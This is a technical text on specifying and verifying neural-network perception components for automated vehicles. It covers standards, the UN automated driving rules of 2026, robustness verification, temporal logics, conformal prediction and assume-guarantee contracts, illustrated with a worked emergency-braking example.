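A requirement on an AI system holds for a set of inputs, called its input space, which can be described in two ways. The semantic input space describes inputs by what they represent in the world, such as rain, a type of road or a pedestrian behind a parked van. The syntactic input space describes them by their form, such as an image of 1000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255.

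Software can check an image's form exactly before the network runs. An image with missing rows fails the check, and the controller can disregard any network output for it. Checking whether an image shows "moderate rain" is much harder, because it requires either a rain sensor, which has errors of its own, or another learned component.

The specification of the interface between the camera and the network also has to state the order of the colours in each pixel. Some cameras deliver them as blue, green, red, while many networks take them as red, green, blue. Without a conversion, every image has the right size and range of values, but the network receives red brake lights as blue.

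Neither description can replace the other. Nearly all images with the right form are noise that no camera on a road would produce, so a proof covering them all would probably fail on images that never occur. The semantic description picks out the images that matter, but software cannot check it exactly.

The ODD is a starting point for the semantic input space, but it is too coarse. The perception team has to add conditions such as the height of the sun, reflections on wet asphalt and dirt on the lens, and find data for each. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises links in both directions between every AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements. The team can use these links to find missing data, for example when a requirement mentions low sun but the test set contains no such images.

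### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and draft UN Regulation No. 185. Both treat the automated driving system (ADS) as the system and identify it by the task it performs. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active ADS performs all the tactical and operational functions needed to operate the vehicle, much as in J3016.

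An ADS can be divided into features. The definition in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, ties each ODD to a feature. One ADS could therefore have a motorway feature and a city feature that use the same network. Evidence about that network from motorway driving would not automatically apply to city driving.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must present a safety case to show that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task, and must validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. UN News reports that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

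The safety case must also address links between the conditions in the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to clarify that these links also exist between particular values of the conditions. For example, the emergency brake's ODD could include both wet roads and speeds of 20 m/s, but the car would be unable to stop in time when the two occur together. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer describe how each feature responds to failures, for instance through redundancy or by withdrawing some automated functions.

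The rules contain few fixed limits that engineers could copy into a proof. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained, in a report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also means that figures such as 8 m/s² of braking, and the reasons for trusting them, appear only in the manufacturer's own argument. Two manufacturers could probably comply while making different assumptions about tyres or maps.

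Standards and regulations are least settled on how to treat staff outside the car. According to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, the UN definitions require the fallback user, who takes over when the ADS issues a request, to be inside the vehicle. J3016 also allows a remote fallback user. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the draft regulation refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination.

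Another proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning. Both would mean that the ADS needs support with tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of the task that includes the tactical functions. If a remote worker tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag and that it may drive on, the worker has made part of a tactical decision outside the ADS. J3016 classes such help as information or advice. Whatever the worker's title, the verifier still has to treat the advice as an input that could be wrong or late, and the safety case has to address that.

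Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) announced it to the parties to its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations in a notice dated 30 July 2026. It will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In June, UN News had expected it to enter into force in "roughly one month". Once in force, it will bind the parties that apply it.

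The global technical regulation, by contrast, has no direct legal effect until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that parties to the separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, are expected to start that process or explain in writing why they cannot. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July 2026, with comments open for a year. The UN drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to its GlobalAutoRegs entry.

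### Gaps between the definitions

The table compares how the documents treat the same event, in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

| Document | Unit under assessment | A missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The item: the systems behind a vehicle function | Covered if a part failed or someone made an error in development |
| ISO 21448 | The intended functionality of the vehicle | Covered even if nothing failed |
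| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI system within its encompassing system | Covered through the requirements that the vehicle level allocates |
| SAE J3016 | The ADS | No requirement, only definitions |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The ADS, mainly at levels 3 and 4 | Covered as part of the driving task |
| UL 4600 | The vehicle and whatever its safety depends on | The safety case must address it |
| UN rules of 2026 | The ADS and its features | The manufacturer must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |

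Responsibility becomes harder to trace when different companies assess different units. Suppose a supplier obtains a certificate for a perception module under ISO/PAS 8800, and a carmaker then seeks approval for a vehicle that contains it. The supplier does not know the vehicle, so it must guess which requirements the carmaker's hazard analysis would allocate to the module. Under ISO 26262, the supplier can treat the module as a "safety element out of context". It writes down the requirements and conditions of use it has assumed, and the carmaker checks that they hold in the real vehicle.

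For a camera network, the conditions of use would have to cover the whole semantic input space, but the supplier can list only the conditions it has thought of. If the carmaker sells the vehicle in a country where many people travel in three-wheeled taxis that the network has never seen, the certificate may remain valid even though the evidence behind it no longer applies there. The carmaker might notice this if it could examine the training data, but the supplier may regard the data as a trade secret.

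The UN rules place the main duties on the manufacturer, which must answer for the whole automated driving system (ADS), including parts it bought. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to demand more than a certificate from a supplier. To complete the safety case, it needs to know how often a purchased module fails, under which conditions, and whether failures tend to occur in a row.

A similar gap exists between the ADS and the brakes. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes, requires an average deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² in its basic test from 100 km/h. The controller in the example relies on 8 m/s². At 6.43 m/s², the car needs 31 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so braking at a reading of 34 m can end in a collision. Meeting the regulation therefore doesn't justify the assumption of 8 m/s², and the ADS developer needs a separate commitment from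 the brake supplier.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment allows automated valet parking to perform the driving task using infrastructure outside the car, including perception sensors. For example, a camera on the ceiling of a car park could be used to detect pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 concerns AI elements in on-board systems, so it would cover a neural network in the car that processes the camera's images, but not an identical network in the building.

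National law can also divide one system between two organisations. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one entity responsible for how the vehicle drives and a licensed operator responsible for dealing with problems on journeys with no user in charge. The full regime has not yet started. When it does, if a remote worker gives a waiting car a wrong answer, the error could concern both organisations. They will have to agree which of them assumes in its safety argument that the worker's answers are right and which must show it.

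## What can be specified about a learned component

When different companies build a car's perception system and controller, the perception supplier has to tell the controller's developers what they can rely on. For a radar, one sentence is enough, as in the emergency-braking example: a reading arrives every 0.1 s and is within 1 m of the true distance. Researchers have proposed several kinds of statement for camera networks, but some of the easiest to check are of little use to a controller.

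### Labelled data

Most perception teams specify a network through its data. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss over m labelled examples,

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the label and the network's output. The team then sets a limit on the errors over a separate set of test images, for example that the network must find 95% of the marked pedestrians. To check this, it runs the network and counts.

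The labels are used in place of the missing definition of a pedestrian or a car, but people do not always apply them consistently. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) wrote a formal rule for when one object hides another and ran it on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. Some of the "largely occluded" labels were inconsistent in 17 of the 21 recordings.

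Labels also don't define the scope of the task. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a classifier should recognise every object within range of the lidar or every object above a certain size in pixels. A carmaker and a supplier could share the same test set and still disagree about which objects the classifier should recognise.

A test score is of little use to a controller, because an average over images does not bound the error in the next output. The score also applies on the road only if the images there come from the same distribution as the test set. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, suggests specifying this assumption separately, as a probabilistic program that describes which scenes occur and how often.

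### Local robustness

Local robustness means that small changes to an image do not make the output wrong. For a network N and a fixed image x, the property is

for every δ in Δ: μ(δ) < β ⇒ N(x + δ) ∉ T(x).

Here δ is a change to the pixels, Δ is the set of changes considered, μ(δ) is the size of the change, β is the limit on that size, and T(x) contains the outputs that would count as wrong. For example, if x is a picture of a stopped lorry, the property could be that the network still reports the lorry when each pixel is made up to two brightness levels lighter or darker.

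Verification tools can cover all these changes at once, which no test can do. The leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer of the network. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools compete. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing.

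Rounding complicates even these proofs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and invalid on another. The organisers specified which software must be used to check counterexamples, which makes the verdicts reproducible. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

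Object detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output many boxes, each with a position. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a reduced version of the detector YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a 1000 by 600 image has over 200 times as many pixels. The property to be verified holds if at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence, so a detector can satisfy it while also reporting objects that do not exist.

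*VerifIoU* (2024) also bounds how far a box can shift when the image changes, by calculating the worst-case overlap between the detected box and the correct one. The paper applies this method to runway detection but leaves open at what distance the detection should be stable and how much overlap is enough, both of which depend on the rest of the aircraft. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models.

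Local robustness would not be sufficient for a controller even if the tools were faster, because the property concerns one recorded image, and the car will never receive exactly that image again. Requiring the same class for every pair of similar images would be too strong. A chain of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so the classifier would have to give every image the same class.

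Seshia and colleagues propose semantic robustness, which compares similar scenes instead of similar pixels. If two scenes s and s′ are alike, the network should give similar outputs for the images they produce:

s ≈ s′ ⇒ N(image of s) ≈ N(image of s′).

Moving the lorry by 10 cm changes thousands of pixels but should change the estimated distance by only about 10 cm. This requirement is closer to what a controller needs, but a network that always reports 60 m would satisfy it. Checking it also requires a renderer, a program that turns a scene description into an image, and the result depends on how realistic those images are.

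### Requirements based on human ability

The limit β in local robustness is often arbitrary, and researchers tend to choose changes that are almost invisible. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead measure how much an image can change before people stop recognising what it shows.

Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, runs from 0 for a change that people cannot see, or that improves the image, up to 1. They define two requirements for each kind of change, such as frost on the image:

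- *Correctness-preservation:* accuracy on images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c must be at least as high as on the original images.
- *Prediction-preservation:* for images with Δᵥ ≤ t_p, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely changed images.

The limits t_c and t_p come from tests on about 2,000 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. The researchers set the limits where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount, which gave 0.84 and 0.91 for frost.

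Their program checks a network by altering images at random within the limits and comparing the results. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. Noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.53% to 99.08%, while changes in contrast lowered another network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%.

Correctness-preservation compares a network only with itself. In an example from the paper, a network classifies one in three images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, so it passes. The limits also depend on the images (t_c for frost was 0.61 for the small, blurry pictures of another dataset), so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes.

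Neither requirement includes a distance or a time, so a controller cannot use them to calculate a braking distance. They are more useful for justifying the conditions in a specification, because they replace a vague phrase such as "light frost" with a measured limit. They also require nothing of the network when fog is too thick for people to see through, but the car must still stop in time, so it has to drive more slowly or use its radar.

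### Logics for detected objects

None of these requirements describes how detections should behave from one image to the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) to do this. Its formulas refer to detected objects, their classes and boxes, and the times at which they appear. A simplified rule that objects must persist is

□ ∀a@x □ ((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃b (b = a)).

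The symbol □ means "in this and every later frame", and a@x is an object a seen at moment x. τ − x and F − x are the seconds and frames since that moment. The formula requires every detected object to be present in the next two frames, provided they arrive within a second. The published version applies only to objects that have just appeared.

A longer formula allows an object detected with high confidence to vanish only if it was near the edge of the image or another object hid it. Another formula requires each new object to receive a class within one second and keep it. In a 0.2-second KITTI excerpt, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian. A weaker version suggested for such cases requires the correct class in at least four out of five frames.

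A monitoring program checks the formulas against recorded detections, often without a separate record of what was really on the road. The program checked a recording of 390 images for faulty occlusion labels in less than two seconds. Some STPL formulas would take far too long to check, so the researchers identified a subset that a program can check efficiently.

The controller can use a limit on how often estimates are missing. Suppose that at most one in any five consecutive distance estimates is missing and the others are within 1 m of the true distance. A missing estimate can delay braking by 0.1 s, during which the car travels 2 m, so the controller can compensate by braking at a reading of 36 m instead of 34 m.

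A network can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian satisfies the persistence rule, because it has no detection to lose. The rules also rely on the tracker to give each object the same identity throughout, so a violation may come from an error in the tracker rather than the network.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies its formulas to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network summarises an image, rather than to named objects. In tests on robots handling objects, the results agreed closely with what had happened. The drawback for verification is that the meaning of the specification now depends on a learned component too.

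### Error bounds under stated conditions

The most convenient statement for a controller is a limit on the error, such as "in daylight and dry weather, the estimate is within 1 m of the true distance". It has the same form as the radar assumption, so the controller can calculate the braking distance in the same way. If the limit in fog is 3 m, the controller can allow for it by braking 2 m earlier.

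Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a general version called a perception contract. For each true state s of the car and its surroundings, M(s) is the set of outputs that the network may give. With a limit of 1 m and a true distance of 40 m, M(s) is every estimate from 39 to 41 m. The contract must satisfy two conditions for a chosen set of safe states:

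- *Conformance:* in every safe state and every listed environment, the network's output lies in M(s).
- *Correctness:* if the controller acts on any output in M(s), the car's next state is also safe.

Established methods can often prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the car, but researchers have so far checked the network's conformance only on data.

While the car is driving, its controller receives the network's output but not the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse to find all the states that could have produced the output, and the controller acts on the riskiest. In the emergency-braking example, if the estimate is 36 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 35 to 37 m, so the controller would use 35 m.

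They tried this on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which perception errors had led to unsafe driving. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to violations of conformance. Sun, Yang and Mitra had earlier used a similar method to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, 2023).

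Data alone cannot easily establish an error limit that holds everywhere. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) shows that robust control needs a limit on the error at every point, and that the number of samples needed to establish one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten values are enough to cover one variable, such as the height of the sun, five variables need 100,000 combinations. An error limit also does not apply to an obstacle the network misses completely, because there is no estimate to compare with the true distance. The specification has to cover missed obstacles separately.

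### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction accepts that some errors will exceed any practical limit and controls how often this happens. Instead of one estimate, it gives a set C(x) that contains the truth with a chosen probability:

P(truth ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

For the emergency brake, engineers could take 999 images that they did not use for training, measure the error in each estimated distance, and sort the errors by size. With α = 0.05, they would use the 950th smallest. If that error is 1.4 m, C(x) runs from 1.4 m below the estimate to 1.4 m above it.

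The reasoning requires no knowledge of how the network works. It assumes that the next image and the other 999 are exchangeable, which means that the order in which they were drawn makes no difference to their probability. The next image's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950.

The method can also produce sets of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". A survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describes a version that rules out contradictory combinations of an object's class, location and action. On driving data, this version shrank the sets by up to 80% without losing the guarantee.

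The 95% coverage is an average over images like those used for calibration. Suppose 90% of them show daylight and 10% show dusk. If the range always contains the true distance in daylight but only half the time at dusk, overall coverage is still 95%. Engineers can calibrate separately for dusk, but only if they have identified it as a condition that matters.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out consecutive errors. At ten estimates a second, a 5% error rate means one error every two seconds on average. The controller can probably tolerate these errors if they are scattered, but not if they all fall in the last second before it must brake.

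### Coverage when the car acts on the estimates

Exchangeability is especially doubtful in closed loop, because the car's own actions affect which images come next. Suppose engineers calibrate the network on recordings of people who brake gently from 60 m. A controller that brakes hard at 36 m will approach obstacles faster, and the front of the car will dip and tilt the camera. The calibration data contain few such images, so the 95% may no longer hold.

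In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulated an aircraft taxiing. A network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and the controller could take only actions that were safe for every position in the predicted set. Higher coverage made failures rarer but produced larger sets, which more often left the controller with no permitted action.

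The calibration data come from a controller that chooses its actions at random. The intended safety guarantee would follow easily if they came from the restricted controller. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting new data and recalibrating, but leave it to future work to show whether this gives the guarantee.

Recalibration is itself difficult because new data change the predicted sets, which change how the car drives, which changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and proposes updating the driving policy in steps, with a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for the resulting change in other people's behaviour. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process stabilises. In simulations with two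 or three road users, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, a 2025 paper on control among other road users, divides the possible situations into regions and calculates a separate error limit for each. It widens these limits, assuming that errors change only gradually between similar situations. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes from outside the loop, such as denser traffic, poorer visibility or different social norms.

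All four methods predict the movements of other road users rather than detect objects in images. They also replace exchangeability with other assumptions, such as how quickly errors can change. These may be easier to defend, but they still need justification. That looks difficult for a camera network, because a small change in a scene, such as the sun emerging from behind a building, can cause a large change in the error.

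### Whose operating domain?

Statements about error limits and coverage depend on a description of the operating conditions, which engineers usually take from the operational design domain (ODD). In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that an ODD describes the world as people see it, whereas a network receives arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are not necessarily hard for the network. In their example, a detector classified a street painting on a building as a bus. A driver would hardly think of street art as limiting where a car can operate.

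If they are right, a network can fail in conditions that the ODD describes as easy, and testing every listed combination of weather and road type may give false confidence. The objection applies to perception contracts because Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the most important environmental factors, and the experts may leave out one that matters only to the network.

Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description for designing the network, then examine the trained network to find the domain where it actually works. Engineers could use the gaps between the two to choose safeguards and to build monitors that detect when the car leaves the network's actual domain. They are unsure how feasible this is, because someone has to translate the network's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and retraining may change the domain.

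Requirements based on human ability keep the human description as the standard and count any mismatch as a failure of the network. This suits the public, who will expect a car to recognise whatever a driver could. The requirements help engineers find failures, but only for the kinds of change they decide to test, which would probably not include street art.

A specification still needs an ODD written in human terms, because an operator has to decide whether to send a car out before its camera has taken a picture. The operator can act on "no driving in heavy rain" but not on a region in a space of pixel values. The specification also needs a check on the images themselves, like the second network in SMIRK, which flags unfamiliar ones. That check will also make mistakes, so the specification must state how often it may miss an unfamiliar image.

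Ryan and McDermid also ask whether a car can tolerate brief departures from the network's real domain. For the emergency brake, that depends on how many estimates the controller can do without. One bad estimate is acceptable if the controller brakes at 36 m, but two in a row are not.

### What a usable specification contains

The controller's developers need a specification that combines several of these forms. The table gives an example for the emergency brake's network, with illustrative figures for obstacle size and range.

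| Part of the specification | Entry for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Interface quantities | Every 0.1 s, the distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest obstacle in the lane, and the time of the image |
| Conditions | A solid, stationary obstacle at least 0.5 m wide and 20 to 60 m ahead; daylight; no more than light rain; speed up to 20 m/s; the image check reports nothing unfamiliar |
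| Tolerance in space | The estimate is within 1 m of the true distance |
| Tolerance in time | In any five consecutive outputs, at most one is missing or outside the 1 m limit |
| Rate | The largest share of approaches to an obstacle in which the network may exceed these tolerances, and the largest number of false obstacles per hour |

The rate counts whole approaches because the car either stops in time or does not. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches fail, engineers need about 30,000 independent approaches under the stated conditions without a failure. If any approach fails, they need more. They also need a separate test for false obstacles on empty roads, since a network that always reported an obstacle could otherwise pass.

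## Composing component specifications with contracts

A specification of the emergency brake's camera network limits the error in its distance estimates. To show that the car stops 2 m short of an obstacle, engineers have to combine this specification with those of the controller, the brakes and the computer that runs the software, and contracts give them rules for doing so.

Specifying components by contract began in software. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare described programs by what must be true before and after they run, and Bertrand Meyer later popularised the phrase "design by contract". Albert Benveniste and colleagues extended the approach to systems with physical parts. The slides *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) argue that a technical contract should accompany the legal one, because a supplier has to develop its part separately, with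 all the information it needs.

### What it means to satisfy a contract

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, both of which are statements about behaviours. A behaviour is one complete course of events, for example the true distance, the reported distance, the speed and the brake request at every moment of one approach to an obstacle. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines a component as the set of behaviours it can show. A component satisfies the contract if G holds in all of its behaviours where A holds.

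Suppose a brake supplier assumes a dry road (A) and guarantees a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² (G). Brakes that fail completely in the rain can satisfy this contract, because it covers only dry roads. Engineers can therefore replace G with the weaker statement "A implies G" without changing which components satisfy the contract. The formulas below use guarantees in this form. If an engineer enters G alone, the formulas apply the guarantee to wet roads too.

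### Replacing and combining contracts

One contract refines another if it can safely take its place. For (A′, G′) to refine (A, G), two implications must hold:

A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can check refinement efficiently when the assumptions and guarantees are linear inequalities.

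Refinement is useful when a supplier retrains a network. Suppose the original contract limits the distance error to 3 m for obstacles within 50 m in daylight. A new contract that limits the error to 2 m for obstacles within 60 m refines the original, so the carmaker can install the new network without repeating the proof for the whole car. A contract with a limit of 1 m that applies only within 45 m does not refine the original, because a controller that has to act at 48 m cannot use that network, although it may well score higher on a test set. In both cases the supplier still has to show that the new network satisfies its contract, which is usually the harder task.

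Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component:

(A1 ∨ A2, G1 ∧ G2),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". If the brakes have one contract for dry roads (6 m/s²) and another for wet roads (5 m/s²), their conjunction accepts both kinds of road and guarantees the figure that applies to each. A related operation, merging, requires both assumptions to hold at once. It suits a network whose accuracy team assumes daylight and whose timing team assumes at most 50 objects in view.

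### Composing two components

Composition gives the contract for a system in which engineers have connected two different components. With ¬ for "not", its assumption and guarantee are

A = (A1 ∧ A2) ∨ ¬(G1 ∧ G2)

G = G1 ∧ G2.

If both components satisfy their contracts, both guarantees hold, so G combines them. The assumption accepts any behaviour in which A1 and A2 both hold. Its second clause also accepts any behaviour in which a component breaks its own guarantee.

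The second clause is necessary because each component is part of the other's surroundings. The controller assumes that the reported distance is within 3 m of the true distance. Nothing outside the car can ensure this, but the network guarantees it in daylight. Consider two approaches in which the report is 8 m wrong:

- *In daylight*, the network has broken its guarantee. The second clause is true, so the system's assumption holds, and the surroundings have done everything the contract asks of them.
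- *At night*, the network has broken nothing, because its contract covers only daylight. The controller has broken nothing either, because it received a bad report. Both clauses are false, so the system's assumption has failed.

The whole system therefore needs its surroundings to provide daylight, but not to keep the reports accurate. Incer and colleagues derive the formula from Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's principle that the system's assumption should be just strong enough that, when one component does its job, the other component's assumption holds.

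The distinction between a broken guarantee and a failed assumption also helps to diagnose a failure. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025) use component contracts to search for the cause of a system-level failure.

The full formula soon becomes too long to read. Pacti, a program described by Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), shortens it by removing the quantities that pass only between components. In their example, one component feeds another, and neither outputs more than it receives. The first accepts inputs up to 2, and the second only up to 1. In Pacti's combined contract, the pair accepts inputs up to 1 and never outputs more than it receives. The contract omits the value passed between the components, and the first component's limit drops from 2 to 1 to protect the second. Pacti also drops the second clause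 of the assumption after using it, because engineers want a list of conditions to meet, without the exception for broken components.

The result can assume more about the surroundings than the exact formula, or guarantee less, but it is always safe to rely on. Pacti's first version handles only linear inequalities. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so engineers would have to fix the speed or approximate the curve with straight lines. Pacti can also work backwards to find the contract of a missing component. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to aerospace design.

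### The braking distance as a composition

The emergency brake example shows what composition adds. Suppose the car now relies only on its camera network, which is less accurate than a radar. The brake supplier commits to a deceleration of only 6 m/s² on a dry road. This is slightly less than the UN's basic brake test requires, so the commitment should be easier to obtain than the earlier one of 8 m/s². The car approaches a solid, stationary obstacle at 20 m/s.

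| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Daylight; the obstacle is within 50 m | The reported distance is within 3 m of the true distance at the time of the image |
| Computer and data links | The electronics are within their normal temperature range | A new image every 0.1 s, and any brake request at most 0.2 s after the image that prompts it |
| Controller | Reports are accurate to 3 m and on time | It requests full braking within 0.3 s of the true distance falling to 45.3 m, and keeps requesting it |
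| Brakes | A dry road | The car slows by at least 6 m/s² from 0.2 s after the request until it stops |

The figure of 45.3 m comes from adding up what the stop requires. For a speed v, a total delay t, a deceleration a and a margin m, braking must be triggered by the distance

D = vt + v²/(2a) + m.

The next image takes up to 0.1 s to arrive, computing takes 0.2 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, so the delay is up to 0.5 s. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 m in that time. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes another 33.3 m. Adding the 2 m margin gives a D of 45.3 m.

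The controller has no access to the true distance. When the obstacle is 45.3 m away, the network may report anything from 42.3 to 48.3 m. To guarantee braking in time, the controller must therefore react to any report of 48.3 m or less. If a report is 3 m too low, the controller reacts when the obstacle is still 51.3 m away, 6 m earlier than necessary.

Two checks remain before the verifier can conclude that the car satisfies Φ. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, set them out for an aircraft that taxis by itself:

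- The components' guarantees together must imply the guarantee for the whole system.
- Each component's assumption must follow from the system's assumption and the guarantees of the other components.

The calculation above covers the guarantees, and the assumptions follow too. The controller needs accurate reports from 45.3 m inwards, and the network provides them from 50 m, so the only remaining assumptions are about the surroundings: daylight, a dry road, a suitable temperature and an obstacle of the stated kind.

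If the road and the brakes are wet, the supplier guarantees only 5 m/s² of deceleration. Braking then takes 40 m, D rises to 52 m, and the controller has to react to reports of 55 m or less. The second check fails because the controller needs accurate reports from 52 m, but the network guarantees nothing beyond 50 m. If the car starts to react only at 50 m, it comes to rest touching the obstacle.

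The network has not changed and still satisfies its contract. The fault appears only when the components are combined, so retesting the network on the same images would give the same result as before, and the perception team would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Engineers can also repair the system without changing the network. Cutting the total delay from 0.5 s to 0.4 s saves 2 m and brings D back to 50 m. Slowing the car slightly, to 19.5 m/s, reduces D to 49.8 m. Extending the network's range by 2 m would probably be the most expensive solution, since the supplier would have to collect new data and repeat its tests.

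The derivation assumes that the network never exceeds the 3 m limit. A real network will sometimes exceed it, so the proof covers only the approaches in which the network stays within the limit. To determine how often the whole car succeeds, engineers need contracts that include probabilities, which Pinto and colleagues listed as a research need in 2023.

### When two components depend on each other

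None of the four contracts depends on itself. The network's assumption concerns only the light and the obstacle, so the verifier can start with the network's contract and work towards the brakes. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest rule for combining such contracts. If one component guarantees a property P under an assumption A, and the rest of the system guarantees A unconditionally, then the whole system satisfies P.

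A real camera network would also need an assumption about the car's motion, because hard braking tilts the camera and sudden steering blurs the image. The network can guarantee good estimates only if the car moves moderately. But the planner can guarantee moderate motion only if it gets good estimates, since a late or wrong estimate may force it to brake hard or swerve.

The two contracts together don't imply that the estimates are good and the motion is moderate. "Good estimates if moderate motion" and "moderate motion if good estimates" are both true of a car with terrible estimates that swerves all over the road. The composition formula doesn't rule out this case either. Neither component has broken its conditional guarantee and neither assumption holds, so the composite contract guarantees nothing about such a run.

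What makes the argument sound is time. Divide the journey into steps of 0.1 s and write the contracts so that each depends only on what has already happened:

- *Network:* if the motion was moderate in every step before k, estimate k is good.
- *Planner:* if every estimate up to and including k is good, the motion in step k is moderate.

At step 0 there is no earlier motion, so estimate 0 is good. The motion in step 0 is then moderate, which makes estimate 1 good, and so on for the whole journey. If an estimate were bad or a motion were not moderate, there would be a first such failure. Nothing would have failed before it, so the component responsible would have broken its contract even though its assumption was satisfied.

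This is a proof by induction over time, and it needs a delay somewhere in the loop. If each guarantee depended on the other at the same instant, the proof would be circular. Pacti avoids the problem by not allowing two components to be composed when each one's assumption depends on the other's output. Engineers must then do the induction themselves.

Some of that work can be automated. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, search for a separate inductive invariant for each component, meaning a condition that holds at the start and no step of the component can break. Together, these conditions form an invariant of the whole system. In two case studies, this was more efficient than searching for a single invariant for the whole system.

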